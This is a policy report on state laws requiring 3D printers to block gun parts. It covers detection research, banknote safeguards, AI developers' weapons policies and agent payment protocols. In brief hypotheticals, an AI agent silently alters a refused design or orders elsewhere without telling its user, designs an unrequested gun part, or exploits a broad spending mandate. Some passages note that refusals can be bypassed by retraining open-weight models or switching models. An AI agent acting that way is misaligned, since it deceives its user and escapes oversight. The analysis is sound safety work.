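From July 2027 at the latest, the California Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard that covers equipping printers with blocking technology and shows that the technology is feasible. If it finds one, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and took the full 24 months, the ban would begin in July 2030. If the standard appeared just before the cut-off in July 2029, the ban could start as late as 2032.

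If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check for one. The law would still exist but would have no effect on printer sales. New York's working group, by contrast, can reconsider its answer at any time.

ASTM could publish a method for measuring how well a product detects gun files without claiming that any product catches all of them, and companies that sell such products have a reason to propose one. Stevenson (2026) is therefore too confident in predicting, in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, that ASTM will never issue a standard because reliable detection is impossible. Stevenson also calls the law "effectively a nothingburger", but the department could decide that good scores on ASTM's method showed feasibility. It may also depart from ASTM's standard, add requirements and borrow from other states' rules, so even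 a modest standard could lead to strict regulation.

The final text makes it unlawful to sell a printer that doesn't meet the department's requirements, but sets no penalty. Government lawyers could probably still sue a seller under California's general unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. A large retailer would presumably obey anyway, but a small importer selling through an online marketplace has less to lose by ignoring the law.

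The exemptions also changed in August. The June version exempted printers made and sold only for certain industries, including aerospace, biomedical and automotive, as well as printers for making police or military guns. The enacted law exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, and lets the department add other exceptions. The text doesn't limit the law to consumer printers, although Everytown describes it as covering them. Unless the department adds an exception, a licensed gun manufacturer in California would be unable to buy a printer capable of making its lawful products.

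*California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports in its headline that existing machines will be exempt. Their owners can keep using them, because the law regulates sales and transfers for payment. The June version also let people resell printers they had bought before the rules applied, but that exception is gone, so selling an old printer without blocking technology would be unlawful once the ban starts. New York's ban on selling or delivering unblocked printers has the same effect.

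California's law probably doesn't cover CNC mills. Its definition of a printer comes from a 2023 law on gun-making code, and neighbouring provisions list CNC milling machines and three-dimensional printers separately, which would be largely unnecessary if "printer" already included mills.

### Other states and the courts

An earlier New York bill, from 2023, proposed background checks for buyers of certain 3D printers. Early in 2026 legislators in Washington State proposed banning the sale of printers without blocking software, according to Fabbaloo's *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*. The law that Washington's governor signed in March regulates gun files and homemade guns instead. New York was the first state to pass a printer requirement. By October Stevenson was warning that other states were considering similar laws, perhaps without California's dependence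 on ASTM.

No court appears to have ruled on either state's printer requirement. A challenge now would be difficult because neither state has told manufacturers what they must install and no seller has yet lost a sale. New York's file offences are easier to challenge because they are already in force. Barros Farrar thinks the states would be in a stronger position in court than the ATF was with its kit rule, because legislatures passed the printer laws and nobody can argue that an agency exceeded its powers. That advantage doesn't apply to constitutional objections. New York expects software to recognise an unfinished receiver, which the Texas judge in the kit case thought people couldn't reliably do.

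### The case for controlling the machine

Supporters argue that other gun laws apply too late, because the police usually learn of a home-printed gun only after it exists. Bauer-Kahan told the Senate committee about a raid in Santa Rosa where police found three printers and 167 guns within reach of a young child. Everytown lists similar cases, including 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. A built-in check might stop someone like an 18-year-old with a shop-bought printer, since many such users would rather give up than rebuild the machine.

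Everytown's *Printing Violence* aims much higher, to make it "impossible to use a 3D printer to print a gun". Neither law can achieve that while millions of older printers remain in use. The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation, but its representative Bill Decker told Lieb that it was mostly a political statement and that criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere. These criticisms matter less if the aim is only to deter people with little skill or patience, though AI agents reduce the need for both.

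David Tobin, who led the campaign against California's bill, told Listek (2026), in *Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry*, that it "regulates a tool, not the crime". Most printer owners will never make a gun, so they would bear most of the burden of the check. Governments do regulate tools this way when the harm is serious and the burden is small, as with child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much the technology costs and how often it blocks harmless print jobs, which nobody can know until a standard exists.

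### Privacy, speech and ownership

Printer files often contain trade secrets or unreleased artwork. EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that sending every job to an online service for analysis would put such designs at risk, and Fabbaloo assumes that every printer would have to be online. Neither statute requires either. New York's definition allows the check to run in the printer's own hardware or firmware, and California's June version described a design in which the firmware evaluates each job itself. But the library of gun files will need updates, and a cheap printer may not have the computing power to search it. The laws also don't limit what a vendor may keep from the files it checks. New York's agency could still require that designs never leave the owner's premises, which would answer much of the objection.

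EFF also opposes the bills on free-speech grounds. A check that wrongly flags a sculpture as a gun part would stop someone from making lawful art. Apart from such errors, a printer requirement restricts less speech than a ban on sharing files, because the owner can still publish, study or discuss a file that the printer blocks.

Barros Farrar describes a longer-term worry that governments or companies could use the same software to block other objects, such as the printed whistles that people used at protests against immigration enforcement, or spare parts that a manufacturer wants to sell itself. Both laws cover only guns and gun parts, so a state would need new legislation to require printers to block anything else. But once every printer has a list of forbidden shapes, adding to it would be easy, and a printer maker could do so for its own commercial reasons without a new law.

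The dispute over repair and open-source software concerns who controls a machine after its sale. Many owners replace their printer's firmware with open-source versions they can inspect and modify. EFF argued that California's original offence of disabling the check would effectively criminalise this. That was somewhat overstated, because the February version applied to owners who disabled a check only if they intended to make guns. But its wording on people who distributed modified printers was looser and could have applied to an honest repair business. The May amendments added a requirement of intent to help others make guns unlawfully, and the July amendments removed the offence.

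But the technology could still restrict owners. One design in the June version would have limited each printer to instructions from a single approved slicer, the software that turns a shape into printer movements. Owners would then depend on the manufacturer to keep that slicer working, perhaps long after it stopped selling the model. The same version required the state to consider designs compatible with open-source software, provided they were as hard to defeat. The August amendments deleted both passages, so California's eventual standard could favour either approach. New York's working group faces the same choice, because a check that owners can easily remove may not meet the "capable of ensuring" standard.

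Fabbaloo reported in August that big industrial manufacturers, such as Stratasys and 3D Systems, had stayed out of the dispute for most of the year, presumably because earlier versions of the law seemed to exempt them. Their customers print confidential aerospace and medical parts and would object strongly to any outside inspection, so the broader final law may have given the hobbyists powerful allies.

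### What a print farm would have to do

A print farm in New York could keep every machine it owned when the sales ban started. Any printer or CNC machine it bought afterwards would need blocking technology, regardless of price. In California the same would apply to printers, but probably not to mills. A farm in Ohio could buy unblocked machines and use them for customers in both states, since neither law regulates the sale of finished objects from ordinary printers. That advantage would disappear if manufacturers put blocking technology in every printer they sold in the United States, as Barros Farrar expects.

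For several years, a print farm would have some printers with the check and some without. A hypothetical farm that has 100 printers and replaces 20 each year would still have 60 without the check two years after the ban starts. If the farm's scheduling software treats a refusal as an ordinary fault, it may send the job to another printer. The farm would get more protection by checking each file once, on arrival, when it also knows who the customer is. But that wouldn't make a new printer legal to sell unless the printer accepted jobs only from the farm's checking system.

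New York's file rules may apply to a gun order before any printer receives it. A customer who knowingly uploads a receiver file to an unlicensed farm is giving gun-making code to an unlicensed recipient. The exception for a reasonable belief wouldn't help a customer who wants the farm to make the part. The offence applies if either the customer or the farm is in New York, so it covers a Texan who uses a farm in Brooklyn and a New Yorker who uses one in Ohio. If an AI agent chose and sent the file, prosecutors would have to show that a person knew what the agent was sending.

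Neither law makes anyone accountable for a blocked job. The farm doesn't have to report the refusal to the police, keep a record of it or tell the customer. The printer maker doesn't have to explain the decision or provide an appeal. New York's right to sue covers harm from the sale of a printer without blocking technology, but not harm from a check that wrongly blocks a bracket. The farm would have to settle a missed deadline with its customer under their contract, and would need a contract with the printer maker to recover the loss.

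If the check clears a part that turns out to be a receiver, neither statute treats the clearance as a defence. New York makes it a felony to manufacture an unfinished frame or receiver, or to cause someone else to, and the federal licensing rules still apply. The farm could use the clearance as evidence of good faith only if its staff did not recognise what they were printing.

The check is the same for human and AI customers, but they may react differently to a refusal. A person whose harmless hook is refused will probably complain, and the farm's staff will then review the design. An agent may change the design or order from another company without telling its user. If the agent had designed a gun part that nobody asked for, the refusal could be the operator's first warning, but only if the farm notified a person as well as the agent.

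## Software that recognises banknotes and gun parts

Neither New York nor California has decided how a printer should recognise a gun part. Many colour copiers already refuse to copy banknotes, and some image-editing programs won't open a scan of one. According to The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025), advocates compare gun-part blocking with these safeguards, which manufacturers added decades ago. Few machine-level controls have lasted as long or annoyed people as little. But copiers can recognise banknotes because central banks print a mark on them that machines can detect, and gun files have no such mark.

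### How machines recognise money

Many banknotes carry the EURion constellation, which the encyclopedia article *Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group* describes as an anti-counterfeiting marking. Its five small rings are repeated across the note, usually as part of the decoration. A copier that detects rings at the right distances from one another doesn't make the copy. It can do this without identifying the note's country or value.

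Central banks also wanted protection on personal computers, because scanners and image software were making counterfeiting easier. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised development of a detection system. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 members, announced the Counterfeit Deterrence System in 2004. It stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note. doc.surf's *Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group* reports that the American watermarking company Digimarc developed the system, so the software probably looks for a hidden watermark rather than the rings.

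Several leading hardware and software companies adopted the system voluntarily. CBCDG says they did so because counterfeit money harms their customers, since nobody compensates a shop that accepts a false note. The companies also risked little, because owners notice no difference in how their machines perform and the software doesn't track what they do. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to make a perfect copy of a banknote. Central banks in countries where the software restricts copying provide images for those who do, such as textbook publishers.

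The effect on counterfeiting is hard to establish. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, CBCDG claims that the technologies it supports deter digital counterfeiting and reduce people's losses, but it gives no measurements. Counterfeiting is low overall, but notes have other security features that the public can check by eye, so the low rate doesn't show that the software is the cause. The software was never meant to stop everyone, and CBCDG calls it one layer of protection among several. Wired ran the headline "Currency Detector Easy to Defeat" in January 2004, the year of the announcement. The software probably helps shopkeepers most, by stopping casual counterfeiters such as a teenager who tries the family scanner and gives up after an error message.

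A central bank designs every note it issues, so it can put a mark on all of them, and a faithful copy reproduces the mark. Other images, such as holiday photographs and invoices, almost never contain it. The people who publish gun files have no reason to add a mark, and nobody can add one for them, so a printer would have to recognise the part itself.

### How a printer could recognise a gun part

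*SAMS* (2026), a paper on securing 3D printing, suggests three ways to detect gun parts: comparing files with a database of known ones, computer vision, and AI analysis of the 3D model. Everytown's 2025 report proposed running checks in slicer software, cloud services that manage print jobs, and the printer's firmware, according to Stevenson's *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws* (2026). A slicer has the complete shape of the part, while firmware usually receives only a list of movements.

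Exact file matching is the simplest method. Software computes a hash, a short code derived from everything in the file, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known gun files. This is very fast, and it practically never stops a harmless job because different files almost never have the same hash. But it recognises only exact copies, and a file can change in many ways without the part changing. Software for screening DNA orders avoids this weakness by looking for matching stretches within an order.

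Shape comparison measures the object a file describes, not the file's exact contents. In one version, called D2, the software repeatedly picks two random points on the surface and measures the distance between them, then graphs how often each distance occurs. A long rod produces many long distances, while no distance on a ball can exceed its diameter. The sensor bracket, with its two arms and four holes, has its own graph, which stays the same whichever way the bracket is turned. The graph doesn't record where the points were, though, so two different parts can have similar graphs.

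Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* uses a more elaborate measure, based on how the object's surface would vibrate if struck. A shape has a set of natural frequencies, much like a bell's overtones. Software can calculate these from the file and compare them with the frequencies of known gun parts.

A trained classifier instead learns which features separate gun parts from harmless objects by processing many examples of both. Some classifiers use points sampled from the object's surface, and others use pictures of it taken from many angles. In *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the general idea to a phone app that identifies trees or flowers. A classifier may recognise a design that is not in a library, but it may also mistake a harmless object for a gun part that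 looks similar.

A check that runs in the printer may have to work from the machine instructions. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed one way to do this. The software read where the nozzle began each movement, plotted these points from three directions, and gave the images to a classifier. The printer could do this before it started printing. This is harder than checking the original model because the same bracket produces different instructions when it lies flat and when it stands on end.

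### What the tests found

The best published results come from Columbia's benchmark. Its developers collected 28 designs for one kind of part, a small device that makes a Glock pistol fire automatically. They then altered the files to disguise the part but keep it printable, which gave them about 9,200 harmful shapes. The benchmark also has 4,400 harmless shapes, including everyday objects and mechanical parts. The final test used about 5,000 shapes that were not in the detectors' training data.

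The vibration method missed two of roughly 4,000 harmful shapes and flagged none of the 1,000 harmless ones. The benchmark's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random harmful file higher than a random harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. The vibration method reached 0.999998, the two AI classifiers reached 0.9989 and 0.9938, and exact file matching got 0.50. Checking a file took about a tenth of a second or less on a laptop, so speed is not an obstacle to running the check in the slicer.

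Correctly passing 1,000 harmless files is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a detector has a very low false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless files would make no mistakes on 1,000 of them about one time in twenty. Ruling out rates above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 harmless files with no mistakes. The developers at Columbia University want a rate below 0.01% for real use, and acknowledge that guaranteeing it would require datasets 10 to 100 times larger.

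They also acknowledge that their detectors would miss a new design that isn't in the catalogue, since every harmful shape in the test was a version of one of the 28 originals. They conclude that "the technology is there," which seems right for known designs of this one device, provided the detector has the complete model. They expect the methods to work equally well on other gun parts but have not yet tested frames or receivers.

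Earlier tests also reported high accuracy, but on easier tasks than a printer would face. Li, Ma and colleagues made 62,200 images from the machine instructions for just 22 models, which they sorted into ten classes, including pistols, toy guns, cups and horses. The best version put 93.6% of the test images in the right class. But the researchers split the images between training and testing at random within each class, so views of the same model probably appeared in both sets. Recognising a familiar object from a new angle is easier than recognising a new gun part.

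They also simulated cameras that watched the object as it was printed. This version was 78.4% accurate and decided, on average, about 70% of the way through the print. When the researchers let it decide much sooner, accuracy fell below 15%. A camera might therefore save little plastic, but stopping a gun part before it is finished would still be useful.

*Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a closely related test that reached 98.16% accuracy on images from 30 models. The researchers had first discarded the images that people couldn't recognise, whereas a printer would have to classify every job. Neither paper reports a false-positive rate, and accuracy is a poor substitute because it also counts errors that wouldn't matter, such as mistaking a pistol for a revolver when the printer blocks both. A false positive, such as mistaking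 a cup for a pistol, would block a harmless job.

Pham, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing*, trained a classifier on D2 graphs. Its average accuracy rose from 42.5% with 100 3D models to 98.03% with 4,000. The test classes were firearms and knives, and the accuracy figures don't show how often the classifier would mistake a bracket for either.

*On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of AI tools that turn a picture into a 3D model. It tested several shape filters on 500 harmful models, 800 ordinary objects and 200 harmless look-alikes, such as toy guns. The harmful category covered knuckle dusters and restricted keys as well as guns. The best filter overall classified more than 85% of the shapes correctly but wrongly flagged about a third of the look-alikes.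 A filter that used only the D2 graph was less accurate overall but wrongly flagged only about 12% of them.

Liu and colleagues also combined a shape filter with two other safeguards, one that checks the original picture and one that retrains the AI tool to produce a plain cube instead of a harmful object. The three together let through fewer than 1% of the harmful shapes but blocked about 11% of harmless requests. A printer would not have the other two safeguards, so its error rate could be quite different. Still, the results contrast sharply with Columbia's. Liu and colleagues had the much harder task of judging whether a shape was dangerous, whereas Columbia checked whether it matched one of 28 known devices.

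### What companies claim

Several companies say they can already detect gun parts. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that sells software for searching 3D models by shape, told Lieb that the technology is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem." *Daring AM* reports that the printing platform 3DPrinterOS worked with Montclair State University on a detection algorithm, and that the Spanish company Print&Go launched a product called 3D GUN'T.

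The claims for 3D GUN'T go furthest. The Truth About Guns' *Software Development Goes Full Brown Shirt on 3D Printing*, a hostile article on a pro-gun site, describes it as software that compares print jobs with a database, uses AI to recognise new or modified designs, and can run in a printer's firmware without an internet connection. It reportedly also logs each job and can watch the printer through a camera. The claim about new designs matters most because Columbia's detectors fail on them. Before a regulator relied on the software, Print&Go would need to publish a test on designs outside its database, along with a false-positive rate.

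In 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, asked the Chinese 3D printer manufacturer Creality to install software that detects common gun parts, and his office suggested a program called 3D GUN'T, as Fabbaloo's *Manhattan DA Urges Creality to Block 3D-Printed Gun Parts via Software Controls* (2025) reported. Prosecutors from across the country made a similar request to Creality, Bambu Lab and Flashforge in a joint letter, according to the Harris County District Attorney's Office's *Harris County District Attorney Sean Teare Calls on Manufacturers of 3D Printers*. The Daily Record reports that some manufacturers have introduced firmware that blocks gun parts. As with banknotes, manufacturers could therefore adopt checks voluntarily before any law requires them, but checks for gun parts are much more likely to annoy their customers.

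### Ten million print jobs

Suppose people send 10 million jobs to printers with a detector, and 100 of the jobs are gun parts. The detector catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless jobs. These numbers are invented, but the 1% is lower than the error rates on look-alikes in Liu and colleagues' tests.

The detector stops 95 gun parts and misses five. It also stops 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless jobs, or about 100,000, so only about one refusal in 1,050 is correct. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, the detector stops about 1,000 harmless jobs, and about one refusal in twelve is correct. The table adds two other rates, including the 0.3% that Columbia's test can't confidently rule out, and assumes a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged job.

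| False-positive rate | Harmless jobs stopped | Correct refusals | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 8,300 hours |
| 0.3% | About 30,000 | 1 in 320 | 2,500 hours |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 91 hours |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 1 in 2 | 16 hours |

Catching the last five gun parts would barely change these figures. But if gun parts were ten times as common, nearly half of the flags from a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would be correct.

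The table also assumes that the detector catches 95% of gun parts at every false-positive rate. Developers usually reduce false positives by requiring a closer match, which lets more gun parts through. A regulator would have to set both rates together, because a manufacturer could otherwise meet a strict limit on false positives with a detector that hardly ever refused anything.

At a false-refusal rate of 1%, an owner who prints 100 objects a year would get about one wrong refusal a year. At 0.01%, it would be about one a century. But these are averages, and people who print things that resemble gun parts would probably get most of the wrong refusals. Someone who makes toy guns or pipe fittings might see several a week, while someone who prints vases might never see one. A test on randomly chosen household objects could therefore show a very low error rate even if the software often refused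 pipe fittings.

### Who could check a refusal

At a print service, a person can look at the flagged job. Similarly, on the file-sharing site Thingiverse, AI flags suspicious uploads and a human decides whether to remove them, according to Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns*. A print service's reviewer would also have the customer's name and order history, and could ask what the part is for.

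With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a print farm that handles 1,000 jobs a day would have about ten false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they would take less than an hour to review, which a business could probably manage. Keeping the reviewer attentive would be harder, because they might go for years without seeing a real gun part, and they would need enough training to recognise one. At 0.01%, the farm would have one false alarm every ten days, and the reviewer could take each one seriously.

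In a home, the obvious reviewer is the owner, but an owner who is deliberately printing a gun part will approve it. The owner is a much better reviewer if an AI agent has started a job that nobody asked for.

The manufacturer could review refusals instead. Owners would have to send it a file only to appeal a refusal, which would protect privacy better than uploading every job. But a parent finishing a school project on Sunday night could not wait until Monday for an answer.

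Small manufacturers would struggle to provide such a service. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) suggests that an outside company might check files for them for a fee, which would raise the cost of printing. A shared service could at least employ reviewers who saw enough cases to become good at the job. If each flag took five minutes to review and the false-positive rate was 0.01%, one full-time reviewer could handle the false alarms from roughly 200 million jobs a year. At a rate of 1%, the same number of jobs would need about 80 reviewers.

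### Whether a shape is enough

Critics argue that a part's shape doesn't reveal its purpose. A member of the Open Source Hardware Association told 3D Printing Industry that a gun component can closely resemble part of a door hinge or a tool housing. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes Phillip Torrone of the electronics company Adafruit making the same point about pipes, tubes, blocks, gears and brackets. EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a device that turns a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun.

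This argument is very strong for simple parts. If a plain tube can go into either a gun or a pump, both files contain the same shape, and no detector can tell them apart. More data and better AI don't help, because the file doesn't contain information about what the tube is for.

The argument is weaker for frames and receivers. Everytown reports that the most common printed guns in the United States combine a printed frame or receiver with factory-made parts. The printed piece has to fit those parts, so its shape can vary less and is more distinctive than a tube. A detector that looked only for frames, receivers and a few other unmistakable parts would make fewer mistakes, but it would miss simpler components that New York's law covers. The list of parts therefore matters as much as the detection method.

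The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he compares it with digital rights management (DRM), software that tries to stop people copying films and music, because both try to prevent a general-purpose machine from doing particular things. Determined people will find ways around the check and share them. Stevenson likewise calls reliable blocking basically impossible, though he accepts that software could detect specific shapes.

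Supporters can accept most of this, because they mainly want to deter casual makers who download a popular file. To do that, a detector needs to recognise only common files and simple variations on them, which is close to what Columbia tested. Stevenson and Columbia's developers both think that software can recognise known designs and that new ones are harder to recognise. They disagree mainly about how many people would bother to look for a way around the check.

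Nobody has published good evidence on how many gun-printing jobs a catalogue of known designs would stop, but researchers could get some by counting how many of the printed guns that police recover came from widely shared files. If most did, a catalogue would have stopped a large share of those jobs, at least until people adapted. New York's planned library of gun files would be a good starting point.

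AI tools weaken the case for relying on a catalogue. Liu and colleagues searched three file-sharing sites for 83 of the restricted objects in their study. They found broadly similar files for 71 but exact matches for only 35, whereas an AI tool can try to copy any object in a photograph. The commercial AI services they tested flagged only three requests, or 0.28%. A casual maker using such a tool may produce a file that isn't in the catalogue without meaning to avoid detection, so common downloads could become a smaller share of the problem.

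Columbia's developers suggest that a future detector should test whether a shape could work as a gun part, instead of whether it resembles a known one. This would require considerable engineering judgement, but AI models that can design a working speakerphone already have some. Such a detector might recognise a new receiver by the parts the receiver could hold. It would still have to classify the plain tube, which could work in a gun.

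## Identity, payment and refusal: controls on the agent and its operator

A detector can't tell what a plain tube is for, but a customer who uses an AI agent has probably told the agent. The developer of the agent's model is therefore often the first company that could refuse to help with a dangerous part. A refusal by the model also affects people who own a printer and would never place an order.

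### What the developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban the use of its models for "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. Because the ban includes procurement, a user breaks it even if the agent only orders a gun part made from somebody else's file.

Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* prohibits using Claude to design, produce, modify or test weapons, including ordinary hardware adapted to deliver lethal force. It also prohibits using Claude to get around weapons licensing, export controls or the terms of other companies' services. If a broker refuses gun parts, a user who has Claude disguise one breaks both the broker's rules and Anthropic's.

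Google's general rule, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), is looser. It bans dangerous or illegal activities, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a homemade gun in a state where making one is legal. Google's *Policy guidelines* for the Gemini app are clearer, listing guides for building weapons among the outputs the app should avoid.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules are stricter than American law, which lets a licensed manufacturer design a receiver. A print service can look up a customer's gun licence, but Anthropic's ban has no exception for licence holders. Anthropic does run programmes that give vetted users more freedom in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it names none for engineering. OpenAI can grant partners exceptions case by case, sometimes under written terms. Its November announcement on engineering also has a section on deploying the models safely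 with "industry collaborators". Case-by-case approval suits a large manufacturer with a legal department much better than a gunsmith who works alone.

Anthropic also has rules for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce any limits on speed, force or temperature, much as the sputtering laboratory's control program did. A hobbyist whose agent starts a CNC mill in the garage would have to meet all these requirements. They don't apply if the agent only writes the mill's instructions and a qualified machinist reviews them before running the machine. Like most of the laboratory limits, these requirements make the machine safe to use but don't control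 what it makes.

To enforce their rules, the developers monitor how people use their models. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated detection and the removal of users who seem to be planning violence. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Developers have one advantage over brokers, because a user who spreads an order across five machine shops may have planned the whole order in one account. But suspending the account doesn't remove a file the user has already saved.

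### Whether the models refuse

There is little public evidence about how models respond to harmful design requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model responds to harmful requests, including when it works as an agent, and to attempts to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. These tests are useful for recognisably harmful requests, but a model could do very well on them and still draw a tube of a certain length and diameter, because that request isn't recognisably harmful.

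The closest published test is the study of picture-to-3D tools by Liu and colleagues, who assumed a user with no CAD skills and an ordinary consumer printer. They collected 114 pictures of restricted objects, expanded the set to 1,057 by altering them, and tested six tools. The tools averaged between 3.12 and 3.66 on the original pictures, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how much of the harmful shape survived. The researchers don't claim that every result would work as a weapon.

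The commercial services in the study flagged almost nothing, and adding an ordinary image filter would not have helped much. The ordinary filters that Liu and colleagues tested caught at most 27.3% of the harmful pictures, and one caught none. A clean studio photograph of a metal component doesn't look violent, so a filter that judges images by appearance has little to detect. A filter they trained for the purpose did much better but flagged 7.4% of harmless look-alikes.

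*Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026) describes a system that produces CAD models from written descriptions, and lists designing harmful or regulated objects among its possible misuses. It recommends human review and specialised safety checks before anyone uses the designs, which leaves the checking to whoever receives them.

Open-weight models set a firmer limit on what refusals can achieve. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. The developer has no account to suspend or conversations to monitor, and users can retrain the model to refuse less. The best closed models may be better at engineering, but a person who wants one simple part doesn't need the best model. Switching models is also easy. *Design physical products with AI*, by earthtojake, offers the public free CAD software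 that works with more than 20 agents and coding tools, so a user whose model refuses can connect another to the same software.

A refusal will still stop some people, particularly those who have only a chatbot on their phone and aren't very determined. The others can get the design, but if they can't make the part themselves, they or their agents have to pay someone who can.

### Buying a bracket through an agent

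Agents need a working payment method to buy things, whether they run on open-weight or closed models, so payment companies can restrict even agents that no developer supervises. Several payment companies have been building systems for purchases by agents. They are mainly concerned with fraud and disputed charges, but the records these systems keep could also help control what agents buy.

Suppose the designer of the sensor bracket wants two made in aluminium by Friday for no more than $80. The Agent Fabrication Network would send the designer a payment link. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases in which the agent completes the payment, and it uses digital signatures to show that a person agreed. The designer's device signs a short document with a secret key that it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody changed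 the document after it was signed.

AP2 calls these documents mandates. The designer first signs an open checkout mandate for two aluminium brackets, costing at most $80 and due by Friday. The agent collects quotes and finds a shop that will make them for $64. A closed checkout mandate then records that exact order. According to *AP2 agent payments protocol explained*, a guide from the payments company Eco, the designer can sign this closed mandate, or the agent can sign it with its own key if the open mandate allows. A separate payment mandate authorises the charge to a particular payment method. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the checkout and payment mandates are linked, each has a receipt, and they can serve as evidence if someone disputes the purchase.

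If the designer later denies ordering any brackets, the shop has good evidence that somebody with access to the designer's key agreed to the conditions. The signature is much weaker evidence that the designer looked at the part, and when the agent signs the final order, nobody may have looked at it. The signatures would be just as valid if the file had contained a gun receiver.

The conditions also limit the agent only as much as the user chooses. "Two aluminium brackets for $80" leaves the agent little discretion, but a busy engineer may prefer to sign something like "parts for the sensor project, up to $500 a month". An agent with its own aim could order a lot under that mandate. The spending cap limits how much money the engineer can lose, but it won't necessarily block a dangerous part, which may cost no more than a harmless one.

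Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the designer instead saves a card in ChatGPT and approves the same purchase there. According to ACP's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the payment details go straight to the shop's payment provider, along with limits on their use. The provider returns a single-use token that stands in for the card number. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which charges it and remains the legal seller. The shop therefore relies largely on OpenAI to have obtained the designer's approval, whereas AP2 would give it a signed mandate.

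ACP has had a slow start. ChatGPT's own checkout feature, which launched with the protocol, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, according to Eco's *ACP agentic commerce protocol explained*. The protocol continues, and PayPal has joined as a payment provider. But there is still little experience of how either system handles disputes, let alone dangerous goods.

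### What the seller learns

A mandate shows that an agent has permission to buy, but Eco points out that AP2 does not establish who the agent is. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to do that by attaching a signed statement of the agent's identity to each web request, so a shop can distinguish a recognised shopping agent from an unknown program. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents and issues them payment tokens. A seller could combine these schemes with AP2 to learn both which agent is buying and what its user authorised.

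The shop receives the checkout mandate, which identifies the items and the terms of sale. The format lets the sender reveal only the details each recipient needs. According to PayPal, the card's issuing bank and the card network can also see that an agent was involved and whether the person was present. If the order goes through a broker, the bank may know that an agent bought the bracket while the machinist who cuts it does not.

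Any agent can call a checkout that uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), but according to the protocol's official site, businesses can accept or decline orders by agent, by transaction or by their own rules. A print service could let agents reorder parts that its staff had already examined, and insist on talking to a person about anything new. This would add little burden, because most repeat orders would go through without delay.

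Payment companies also vet the businesses that run agents. Adyen's *Delegated payment spec* requires an agent platform to pass a security review and meet the card industry's strictest data standard. This protects card numbers but does not restrict what the agent buys. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) restrict goods directly. They ban the sale of certain categories of products through its shopping features, and apply to product listings, merchants and linked web pages. Such a list works well for a shop with a catalogue, but a custom part has no listing until the customer uploads the file, so the platform would still have to rely on the print service to recognise the part.

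### Who is responsible for the order

A mistaken order for a custom part is worse than one for shoes because the shop can't resell the part. The Star's *'Agentic commerce'* reports that lawyers have not settled who is liable when an agent buys the wrong product or is tricked by a fraudulent shop. Specialists at the German technology magazine c't advise people to confirm every purchase manually, set spending limits and never give an agent full access to a bank account.

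Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A user therefore can't get out of an order merely because software placed it. Cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions are harder. The mandates would help there, because a court could compare the order with the signed conditions.

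*Protocol Deep Dive*, a summary of an earlier version of AP2, says the protocol's designers wanted whoever decides a dispute to be able to assign responsibility to a real user, merchant or card issuer in most cases. Their examples distinguish a wrong item that the user approved from one the user never saw, and include stolen accounts. Anthropic's contract with its customers makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Because that contract is between Anthropic and its customers, it doesn't settle what a court would decide if a machine shop, or someone injured by a part, sued Anthropic.

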